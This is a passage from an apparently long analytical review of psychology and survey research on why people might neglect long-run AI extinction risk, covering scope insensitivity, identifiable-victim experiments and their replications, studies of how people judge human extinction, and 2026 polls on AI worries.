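These results make the usual form of the argument for neglect much weaker. Suppose distance raises abstraction by 0.12 standard deviations and, generously, that each standard deviation of abstraction lowers feeling by a full standard deviation. Distance would then lower feeling through abstraction by only 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.28 using the higher figure from Sánchez and colleagues. An effect that small could not explain why someone ignores a danger they believe might kill everybody.

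The likelihood result matters most here, since long-run AI risk is distant mainly because it seems hypothetical. An earlier study with 26 participants found an effect of 0.84 for likelihood. Calderon and colleagues found an effect of 0.03 with almost 3,000 participants.

None of these experiments was about AI or any other catastrophe. They used everyday examples such as painting a room or brushing teeth, and even a 5% chance that a friend will move house is an unlikely but familiar event. The results might be different for an event with no precedent. Larger distances might also have larger effects. Soderberg and colleagues found bigger effects in studies with a wider gap between the near and distant dates, but that pattern comes from the same small studies whose results have held up badly.

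The evidence also weakens Robin Hanson's argument that people exaggerate long-run AI risk, which also assumes that distance makes thinking more abstract. If distance hardly changes how abstractly people think, the fact that a risk is distant gives little reason to expect people either to neglect it or to panic about it.

Distance could still reduce concern through discounting, without making anyone think more abstractly. Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012) describe a well-known pattern in which people prefer $5 now to $10 tomorrow, but prefer $10 in 366 days to $5 in 365 days. They care a lot about a short delay that starts now, but very little about the same delay in the distant future. People with this pattern might worry much less about an AI catastrophe expected in five years than about one expected next month, yet hardly distinguish between one in 40 years and one in 45. Unlike steady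 discounting, the pattern is also inconsistent, because their preference will reverse as the date approaches even if they learn nothing new.

People may also treat a distant danger as less probable. Someone who hears that a catastrophe is decades away may assume it will probably never happen, or that somebody will prevent it in time. Either assumption is a belief about the world, so evidence about AI could change it.

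Many studies have measured how distance affects judgments and choices rather than abstraction. Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects on abstraction could produce the large effects on behaviour found in these studies. Distance may affect behaviour through another mechanism, or publication bias may have inflated these results too. The experiment that used personalised simulations to make satellite cybersecurity risks feel closer is consistent with the first explanation, but it does not identify the mechanism.

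In the case of AI, researchers could separate these explanations by varying the date and the probability of a catastrophe independently. If discounting is responsible, people who accept the stated probabilities should still worry more about a 5% chance of catastrophe in 2030 than about the same chance in 2060. If the date matters only because a later catastrophe seems less likely, the difference should disappear once people accept that the two chances are equal.

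## Experiments on numbers of victims and named victims

Even if distance hardly changes how abstractly people think, they may neglect long-run AI risk because they respond too little to large numbers of victims, or because nobody can name or picture those victims. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas for decades, mostly by asking people how much money they would give to a cause.

### Birds in oil ponds

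In the best-known test of scope insensitivity, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Some shoppers read about 2,000 birds, some about 20,000 and some about 200,000. The three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by 10%.

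The oil company Exxon sponsored the study. In contingent valuation, economists use surveys like this one to price things that nobody sells, such as a clean coastline. An oil company has an obvious interest in showing that the answers are unreliable.

Carson, an economist who designs such surveys, criticizes the study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). The questionnaire described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Shoppers who relied on those descriptions had little reason to value the first two differently. A few people also gave very large answers, which can hide a real difference between groups.

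David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud as they answered. After Carson removed the six largest answers, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $38 to $45 to $61. But a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 58%. Carson accepts that the original study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

### Cancer risk in drinking water

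*Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) reports a more careful survey, which dealt with human deaths. Interviewers spoke with 237 people in Herrin, a small town in Illinois. Chlorine kills germs in the town's water but leaves behind chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 to 30 years later. Interviewers explained the risk with diagrams and comparisons to smoking, then asked how much more each household would pay for water every year to have the town filter the chemicals out. Each person valued three possible filter systems, which offered small reductions in risk for one group and larger reductions for the other.

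Households offered an average of $3.78 a year to prevent 0.04 deaths per 100,000 people, and $15.23 to prevent 2.43 deaths per 100,000. They offered only four times as much for a reduction in risk about 61 times as large.

Yudkowsky's popular essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes this as a 600-fold increase in risk because it gives the smaller figure as 0.004. Carson and Mitchell's figure of 0.04 is much more plausible, since the larger filter system would have removed 45 times as much of the chemicals as the smaller one (0.45 parts per million, compared with 0.01).

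Economists often describe results like these with a power curve, in which payment is proportional to the risk raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the risk doubles the payment, and an exponent of 0 means that the payment never changes. The two payments in Herrin imply:

exponent = log(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ log(2.43 ÷ 0.04) ≈ 0.34

With this exponent, people pay about 2.2 times as much for a risk reduction ten times as large. The mistaken figure of 0.004 gives an exponent of 0.22, making people look considerably less sensitive than they were. Carson and Mitchell fitted curves to all six filter systems and got exponents from 0.36 to 0.63, depending on how they treated extreme answers and whether they adjusted for a system's rank among the three on offer.

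The next table shows how many times as much people would pay to prevent 8 billion deaths as to prevent 1,000 if these curves held at that scale.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Payment for 8 billion deaths relative to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | The mistaken 600-fold figure | 33 times |
| 0.34 | The two payments above | 220 times |
| 0.36 | Lowest fitted exponent | 300 times |
| 0.63 | Highest fitted exponent | 22,000 times |
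| 1 | Payment in proportion to deaths | 8 million times |

This is an extrapolation, not a prediction. The largest reduction in the Herrin survey was about 220 times the smallest, while 8 billion is 8 million times 1,000. Respondents were also considering small risks to their own town, and they may think quite differently about human extinction, which separate experiments have examined. The choice between 0.34 and 0.63 alone changes the answer a hundredfold. Even the smaller payment is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $1.02 to $6.54.

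Still, the table helps check the argument that numbing leads people to rank extinction below smaller harms. On a logarithmic scale of feeling, 1,000 deaths score 3 and 8 billion score 9.9, or about 3.3 times as much. All the curves from Herrin are much steeper. If people also reduced their concern in proportion to the probability, a 1% chance of extinction would matter to them 2.2 times as much as 1,000 certain deaths with an exponent of 0.34, and 220 times as much with an exponent of 0.63. So people could be very insensitive to numbers and still rank extinction above smaller harms.

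### How much sensitivity good surveys find

Carson argues that people respond to numbers when researchers describe the choice clearly. He lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued a larger or smaller version of the same thing, and the group valuing the larger version offered to pay significantly more. By his account, only a handful of studies clearly failed to find this. They tended to have small samples, poor descriptions, or interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, where people are less attentive.

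Some famous evidence is also weaker than its reputation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of about 50%. In another survey, people offered an average of $79 to protect 57 wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountains and $29 to protect one of the largest, which had about a tenth of the land.

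These results refute the claim that people ignore numbers altogether. They don't show that people give numbers enough weight, because Carson tests whether people offer to pay more for a larger amount, and he says the test doesn't specify how much more they should offer. In the wilderness survey, people offered 2.8 times as much for about ten times as much land.

Carson and Mitchell's results show the same pattern. They calculated how much people in Herrin would collectively pay for each death prevented. In one set of estimates, this amount fell from $3.5 million for the smallest reduction in risk to $113,000 for the largest. Carson and Mitchell note that standard economic theory predicts payments roughly in proportion to the reduction in risk over a fairly large range, as long as the cost is small compared with people's income. By that standard, people in Herrin took the size of the reduction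 into account but gave it far too little weight.

### Why larger numbers add so little

Kahneman and two colleagues proposed that people judge by a typical image. Someone who reads about the oil ponds pictures an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and decides how much to pay based on the feeling this produces. The picture is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Another explanation is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They give enough to feel they have done their duty, and that amount depends on their personality and finances, not on the number of birds. The Herrin survey offers some support for this. For the reduction of 0.04 deaths, 87% of people would pay nothing, compared with 58% for the reduction of 2.43. Those who would pay something averaged about $29 for the smaller reduction and $36 for the larger, so most of the difference came from more people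 agreeing to pay rather than from each paying more. But only about 16 people would pay for the smaller reduction, so their average is not very reliable.

Yudkowsky suspects that both explanations are partly right, and concedes that it is hard to design an experiment that separates them.

Budget limits offer a less damning explanation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that someone willing to pay $100 to save 10 swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000. They might reasonably offer what they consider a fair share and hope that others do the same. This explains why payments level off when the sums become painful, but it doesn't explain the bird study very well. Shoppers who offered $80 for 2,000 birds could presumably have afforded more than $88 for 200,000. It also doesn't explain the flood-protection experiment, in which people spent less than a quarter of an imaginary public budget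 to save thirty-two lives.

People may also doubt that a large programme will work. In one survey on Carson's list, people valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they found the complete plan implausible. Similarly, someone who would pay little to eliminate the risk of extinction from AI may not believe that anyone can. Evidence that a programme works should persuade this person to pay more, but it should make little difference to someone who has already bought enough moral satisfaction.

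The share of people saved may matter as well as the number. In a 1997 study, people supported a health programme for Rwandan refugees much more when it would save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than when it would save the same number in a camp of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, has since reopened the question, so it is best to treat this as a hypothesis. If it is right, it should make extinction seem more important, because preventing it would save everyone.

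### Comparing numbers side by side

People judge a number more easily when they can compare it with another. Carson reports that people who put a value on several versions of something almost always offer to pay more for the larger ones. Critics reply that these people are just trying to look consistent, and would offer more for anything described as bigger.

In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people put a value on three successive rises in the water level. They offered more for the second rise than for the first, but much less for the third, which would have toppled many of the rock towers that make the lake famous. They evidently considered the consequences and not just the amount of water.

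However, people can get the order right and still misjudge the size of the differences. One group in Herrin offered $23.73 to prevent 1.33 deaths per 100,000, the largest of the three reductions they considered. Another group offered $15.23 to prevent 2.43 deaths per 100,000, the smallest of their three. The second group offered about a third less money for a reduction nearly twice as large.

Carson and Mitchell interpret this as strategic answering, since people who want the strongest filter have a reason to exaggerate its value and understate the value of the others. But people might also have judged each option partly by its rank. If so, a survey that lists extinction beside job loss and fraud could help people rank them correctly while doing little to convey how much worse one is than another.

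Comparison can also make people less generous. In an experiment by the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people who considered only one named victim gave more than people who considered only a group of named victims. Those who considered both gave similar amounts to each, but fewer of them gave anything, and their average donation was smaller.

### Rokia and the statistics

In the most famous experiment on the identifiable victim effect, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each to complete an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and read that their money would go to her. Others read statistics about food shortages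 affecting millions of people in several African countries.

Half the people in each group first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. It gave the example of "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and attracted more than $700,000 in donations. The researchers wanted to know whether people who knew about this inconsistency would correct it, and in which direction.

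| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to the statistical victims, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The lesson narrowed this gap by reducing gifts to Rokia, and did not significantly increase gifts to the statistical victims. If this result is reliable, AI safety campaigners who lecture the public about its bias towards visible victims may reduce concern for those victims without increasing concern for future ones.

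Participants may have taken the lesson as a hint that they should give less to individuals. To check, Small and colleagues gave 99 other people one of two versions of the lesson. One said that people react more strongly to individuals, and the other said that they react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference.

In a third experiment, with 159 people, the researchers put the statistics about millions of other hungry people in the same letter as Rokia's story. Adding the statistics reduced the average donation to Rokia from $2.38 to $1.43. People who saw only the statistics gave an average of $1.14.

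In the last experiment, 165 people either worked on arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby", before seeing the letter. These tasks were meant to change how people were thinking without mentioning victims. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia an average of $1.19, compared with $2.34 from those who had answered questions about their feelings. Gifts to the statistical victims were about $1.50 in both groups.

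Small and colleagues conclude that people quickly feel sympathy for an individual, and that careful thought can suppress sympathy but can't easily create it. Their evidence for the role of sympathy is weak. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with donations among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (.55, against .33 to .39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

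Rokia's letter also differed from the statistical one in several ways at once, with a name, a photograph, a story and a single recipient. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already isolated one part of the effect. In their laboratory, some participants lost money, and others could give some of their own money to the losers. People gave more when the experimenters had already determined who the losers were than when they were about to do so, although the donors knew nothing personal about the losers in either case.

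In a field study, Small and Loewenstein asked for donations to build a house for a needy family. People gave more when they read that the charity had already selected the family than when they read that it would select one later, though nobody learned which family it was.

This version of the effect is the most relevant to future dangers, whose victims usually don't exist yet or could be anybody. Extinction by AI is unusual because people already know who would die if it happened soon, but not whether it will happen.

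### Attempts to repeat the named-victim experiments

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. This corresponds to an effect size of about 0.1, roughly a ninth of the difference in the first Rokia experiment. The largest study in the analysis had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of .004. To Lee and Feeley, the results looked reliable mainly for a single victim, or for appeals with features such as a photographed child, poverty, little responsibility for the need, and a request for money.

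Even the small average effect probably reflects publication bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results with a method that adjusts for this bias and estimated a correlation of .002 (95% interval 0 to .004). Any average effect across these studies is therefore too small to matter in practice.

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia research, using hypothetical donations. *Sympathy and callousness* had used an appeal with all the features that Lee and Feeley associate with a reliable effect, so it was a promising candidate for replication. But Maier and colleagues found no effect, and their confidence interval excludes effects much larger than about 0.1 standard deviations. This also makes the result about teaching doubtful, because a lesson can't correct a tendency to give more to named victims if people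 don't have that tendency.

Another large replication tested an influential finding from Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect*. The original study varied whether people saw identifying details and whether they read about one sick child or eight. A single identified child attracted considerably more money than a single unidentified one, but identifying a group of eight made little difference.

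Other researchers repeated this in 2019 with 2,003 Americans recruited online, and published the results in 2024. They analysed answers from 1,835 participants after excluding the others under rules set in advance. Participants read that the child or children would die without a drug costing $500,000, then imagined that they had just earned $5 and could donate any whole number of dollars. Naming the children and showing their pictures made no detectable difference, whether there was one child or eight.

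The replication's measure had a weakness: it capped offers at $5, whereas the original study let people name any amount. The average offer was about $3, but in one version about 36% of people offered the full $5, and some of them might have given more to a named child if the scale had allowed it. However, the researchers also asked people how distressed and how sympathetic they felt, on separate scales, and found no effect of naming on those ratings either.

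The same data did show a difference for social distance. People offered 0.24 standard deviations less to children with Russian names who were described as Russian than to children described as American. The effect is modest, but it shows that the measure could detect some differences between victims.

The replication also tests sensitivity to numbers. The drug cost $500,000 in total whether it would save one child or eight, so a donation to the group should have seemed up to eight times as valuable, but people offered about the same amount for both. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help than smaller ones, which supports the more pessimistic version of numbing. Publication bias may have inflated this result, as it seems to have done for named victims. The best-supported pattern is that help rises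 slowly or not at all as the number of victims grows.

Scope insensitivity, in the sense of giving numbers too little weight rather than ignoring them completely, has much better support than the identifiable victim effect. It appears even in surveys by Carson and Mitchell, who set out to show that people do respond to numbers. Naming a victim probably has close to no effect on small donations, on average. Arguments that people neglect long-run AI risk should therefore rely more on how poorly people respond to large numbers than on the lack of an identifiable victim.

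### Named victims outside the laboratory

The failed replications involved small or imaginary donations, usually made after reading a few paragraphs. They do not rule out an effect of named victims in public life. Small and colleagues list several individuals who attracted large sums, including Ali Abbas, a wounded Iraqi boy for whom people in Europe quickly raised £275,000. People also gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii.

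Such stories are weak evidence on their own, because most sick children and stranded dogs attract no attention. But experiments could easily miss an effect that is large and rare. Suppose that one named victim in 10,000 attracts an extra $700,000 and the others attract nothing extra. Naming a victim would then raise an extra $70 on average, yet researchers who tested a single photograph would almost certainly find no effect.

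A named person may also matter for reasons other than sympathy. A journalist needs somebody to interview. A court generally needs a plaintiff who has suffered harm, and families have been able to sue over chatbots because they could point to a particular death or injury. Legislators sometimes name a law after a victim, as with Megan's Law in the United States, which makes the law easier to explain and awkward to oppose. However, some researchers have found that stories about one person produce less support for policies to help people in need than stories that give statistics about the wider problem.

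Near-term AI harms could therefore lead to more news coverage, lawsuits and laws than long-run risk, even if no individual cares more about a named victim than a statistical one. A test of this would compare how journalists, courts and legislators treat harms of similar size with and without a known victim.

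## Experiments on how people judge human extinction

Human extinction would kill more people than a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, and it would leave no survivors to rebuild, have children or finish what people have started. People give only a little more when a disaster has more victims, so the additional deaths alone should make extinction seem only slightly worse to them. Several experiments have tested how much the lack of survivors matters to people.

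### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank these in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and 99% dying than between 99% and 100% dying. He thought the second difference was bigger, because the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild civilisation.

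Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of this question. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

The answer gives a rough measure of how much someone values humanity's future. With 8 billion people alive, killing 80% means 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths should find the first 80% four times as bad as the last 20%. To find the last 20% worse, a person must also count the loss of the future, and count it heavily:

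1.6 billion deaths + lost future > 6.4 billion deaths, so lost future > 4.8 billion deaths

People who judge the deaths of the first 80% of humanity to be worse than the deaths of the last 20% may still care about the future. Someone who thought losing the future was as bad as 4 billion deaths would still give this answer.

### What people answered

Schubert and colleagues first found that people want to prevent human extinction. Of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average rating across the sample of the need to prevent it was 6.0 out of 7.

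In the main experiment, the researchers randomly gave each of 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the comparison. They then repeated it with 855 Americans. Only people who ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% as worst (between 78% and 92% of each group) then judged which difference was greater. The table shows how many of them found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning they judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%.

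| Version | What it described | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term reminder | As in the control, with a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
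| Very good future | Humanity enjoys a long and much happier future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

Leaving out people who gave an unexpected ranking could have distorted the comparison, because the versions may also have affected the rankings. But including everyone lowers the British figures by only 4 to 11 percentage points, and the other four versions all remain far above the control.

Schubert and colleagues included the zebras and the sterilisation because they expected people to focus less on immediate suffering in those cases. The results mostly fit, although the American increase for sterilisation could have been due to chance (p = 0.059). But sterilisation still causes immediate harm, because many people badly want children, and sterilising 80% of the population hurts four times as many of them as sterilising the remaining 20%. Another possible explanation for the zebra result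 is that people are used to hearing the loss of animal species described as a special kind of harm.

A small sample of Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% finding extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the version where the future would be very good. The researchers also used an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In this group, 24 of the 28 who answered the control question (86%) found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may motivate people to work on the problem. Joining such groups could also lead people to the judgment, since they are likely to hear Parfit's argument there.

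These repeats all came from the original team, and no independent group appears to have published a replication.

### Whether the prompts suggest an answer

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often neglect the long-term consequences of extinction. Reminding participants of those consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, as we would expect if many had overlooked them.

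But the reminder contained both a request, in bold type, to consider "the long-term consequences" and an explanation that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed most people, but not from one that killed everyone. Participants could easily have guessed which answer the researchers had in mind. The control version did not mention recovery, so some people may have assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of its population. For people with that assumption, the reminder provided new information rather than drawing attention to something they already valued.

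Two more versions of the question would help separate these explanations. One would tell people only that humanity would recover, and the other would ask them, just as emphatically, to consider the immediate deaths. If the second version shifted answers equally far in the other direction, people would probably be following whatever the question emphasised.

The version with a very good future describes a world without war, crime or sadness, which makes extinction a much greater loss. A person can, without contradiction, find extinction uniquely bad in that world but not in ours. The Americans in the first survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one tended to think extinction worse (a correlation of .51). So the 77% figure shows that people take the quality of the future into account, but not what they would think about extinction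 if they reflected more.

Some evidence for the effect of reflection does not depend on prompts. In both Britain and the United States, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is only a correlation, and Schubert and colleagues call it suggestive.

Even if the reminder only corrected an oversight, it left most of the disagreement in place. It reduced the share who denied that extinction was uniquely bad by about a third in Britain (from 77% to 50%) and about a quarter in the United States (from 81% to 61%). Those who still denied it either ignored the reminder or had another reason for their answer.

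### Whether denying it is a mistake

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths caused by the process. On further-loss views, it is also bad that humanity no longer exists.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) defends a view of the first kind using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction can be wrong because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes existing people, but not because it prevents millions of people from being born or because civilisation would be lost.

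The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds nearly the opposite view, that extinction is the worst outcome that could realistically happen. He discusses an imaginary pill that gives everyone alive the best possible life but makes them all infertile. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse, and that the explanation must involve the people who would have had good lives but will never exist. He also appeals to consistency. Nearly everyone agrees that creating a child who will be miserable is bad, so the absence of a child who would have been happy should also count against an outcome.

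Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts much of this, including that possible people matter and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. She denies that the two children are alike in the way McMahan's argument requires. The miserable child exists and suffers in the world we are judging, while the happy child misses out only in a world where that child never exists. Roberts argues that such a loss does not count against that world. In her view, parents must do well by the children they have but have no duty to have any. On this view, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival if nobody else is worse off.

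Roberts' argument leaves out some reasons for finding extinction uniquely bad. Torres lists several, including the loss of unfinished projects such as science, and the possibility that humans are the only beings in the universe who can act on moral reasons. Someone who sees no value in creating more happy people might still regret extinction for these reasons.

People who deny that extinction is uniquely bad may not share Roberts' view about creating people. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad overall. Participants rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. On average, they saw value in creating happy people, rating the addition of an extremely happy person 5.06 and an extremely unhappy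 one 3.08.

This suggests that some people overlook something they value when they consider extinction. But the evidence is modest, and many people can be neutral even when the average is not. Answers to a similar question in the first survey by Schubert and colleagues averaged only 4.45. Reinstein summarises two reviews of the study by Caviola and colleagues, commissioned by The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. One reviewer had only "weak confidence" in the result, expecting answers to depend on which populations people compare. The other worried that the questions forced people to think in utilitarian terms they might not accept.

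Beliefs about how long humanity will last also matter. Schubert and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least 10^16 people could live in the future, more than a million times the present population. On that estimate, losing the future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths even if each future life counts for only one two-millionth as much as a present death. Someone who expects a short future can reach the opposite conclusion even if they count present and future people equally. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, cite a projection of about 19 billion births by 2200. Suppose that humanity will end that year anyway, and that killing 80% of people also prevents 80% of those births. Killing the first 80% then prevents about 15 billion births and killing the last 20% only about 4 billion, so the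 first 80% is worse in both deaths and prevented births.

So a person's answer to Parfit's question can't show on its own that they have made a mistake. To find a mistake, researchers would also have to ask that person how long they expect humanity to last, whether they think it could recover, and how much future lives matter to them.

The answer also matters less for AI than it might seem. Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts that AI will kill everyone, but still regards extinction in a global catastrophe as the worst case because it has the highest possible death toll.

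### A 5% chance and a 30% threshold

People can think extinction would be terrible without thinking that preventing it should come first. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin report five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Participants wanted society to spend far more on prevention, but saw it as one of several important issues.

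By the benchmark for bias, priority depends on how much of the risk extra effort would remove, as well as on the size of the risk. This pair of answers is therefore not necessarily strange, even though a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the priority by six, so someone who gave both median answers would be treating some other problem as about six times as good a use of effort as preventing extinction is now.

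Suppose the other problem is a disease that will certainly kill 100 million people this century, and a given sum of money would prevent 12% of those deaths, saving 12 million lives. If the same money would remove 0.5% of the extinction risk, it would save an expected 2 million lives when the risk is 5% and 12 million when the risk is 30%, so the right threshold is 30%. But if the money would remove 5% of the extinction risk, it would already save an expected 20 million lives at today's 5% risk, and the right threshold would be 3%.

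The gap between 5% and 30% is therefore compatible with careful reasoning if people doubt that much can be done about extinction, but it would be evidence of bias if they think the risk is fairly easy to reduce. The two medians may also come from different people, so the gap may not describe any one person's views. People who have never thought about the chance of extinction may say 5% just to mean that it is low.

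Coleman and colleagues also found that judgments about the relative importance of preventing extinction were hard to shift with reasoned arguments. One short reminder had a large effect in the earlier experiment, but it affected answers about how bad extinction would be, and people can change their minds about that without changing what they think society should do first. If they rank prevention below other issues because they doubt it would work, arguments about the value of the future should have little effect.

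### Concern for later generations

People may also give extinction low priority because they care less about those who will live later. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) tested this in eight studies with 6,866 participants. In one, 903 people rated their agreement with statements such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". They rated these statements for people living 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now, in random order.

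For the first period each person saw, average agreement was about the same for 100 years (6.10 out of 7) as for 10,000 (6.05). Agreement fell only when people compared periods. Those who started with 100 years gave 10,000 years an average of 5.52. Distance in time may therefore reduce concern mainly when something closer is available for comparison, as it usually is when governments set priorities. However, agreeing with such statements requires no sacrifice, and nearly everyone agreed.

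In later studies, participants rated their concern about several periods side by side, from 1,000 to a million years ahead. Most people were less concerned about more distant periods, but roughly 20% expressed high concern for every period. That is close to the share who found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, though nobody seems to have checked whether the two groups are the same kind of people.

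Law and colleagues asked about 500 Americans which of the next 50 generations deserved any moral concern. On average, their concern extended 28 generations, or about 700 years. A second group of about 500 guessed that other Americans' concern would extend 21 generations. People also underestimated how many generations others wanted the government to consider, guessing 13 when the true average was 16. Individual answers varied greatly, and even slight concern for a generation counted. Still, if people hold back partly because they think others don't care, as bystanders do when nobody else reacts to smoke, a mistaken belief about other people could explain some of the neglect of future generations.

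Concern for future generations may also be easier to change than the priority people give to preventing extinction. In a six-country experiment described in the Akron Legal News, an exercise increased participants' moral concern for future generations. The increase persisted even when they had to divide a fixed number of points among future generations, family members, strangers, nature and others. But allocating points on a questionnaire differs from allocating public money, and greater concern would raise the priority of preventing extinction only among people who think prevention can work.

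## Opinion surveys on which AI harms worry the public

In polls by several organisations in September 2026, most Americans said they were worried that AI might destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Public warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) shortly before the poll may have raised these figures.

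Two other polls that month had similar results. In a survey of 2,064 adults commissioned by *Politico* and described in Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

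Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those surveyed, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. The answers indicate who people fear would cause the harm, but not how far away they think the danger is. Both options were about harm to humanity, and someone who used AI to design a plague could cause extinction too, so the result doesn't show that people care more about familiar, near-term dangers than about long-run risk.

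*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that allows a better comparison. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If people cared much less about dangers that feel distant, many more of them should have given protecting workers that rating. But "human control" could also mean a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis, and when most people rate both goals near the top of the scale, there is little room for a difference to appear.

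### How much depends on the question

A person can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival while thinking it very unlikely to kill anybody. Fewer people agree when the wording is stronger. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about a technology causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

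Both of those polls came before September, so some of the difference may reflect a real rise in worry. But attitudes to AI in general had not changed much. In September, 53% of people told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. People may be concerned about extinction because they think it is probable, or because it would be terrible, even if they put the chance at one in a million.

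Some people will agree with almost any alarming statement. In a 2023 YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Some of the 25% may sincerely expect hostile aliens, but a figure that high suggests that many of the 27% who told The Argument that extinction by AI was likely do not hold the belief firmly. Pollsters could measure the tendency to agree by asking half of their sample whether AI will end humanity and the other half whether humanity will survive AI. If the tendency is strong, the two halves will give contradictory answers.

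People can also express concern in a survey without giving anything up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, but respondents didn't have to say what they would sacrifice. When respondents to the *Politico* poll had to choose, 48% said that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. The lower figure suggests that support for safety standards would fall below 86% if the question specified what people would lose. But a pause is a more drastic policy than safety standards, so the figure doesn't show that support disappears once people consider the trade-offs.

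### Changes since 2023

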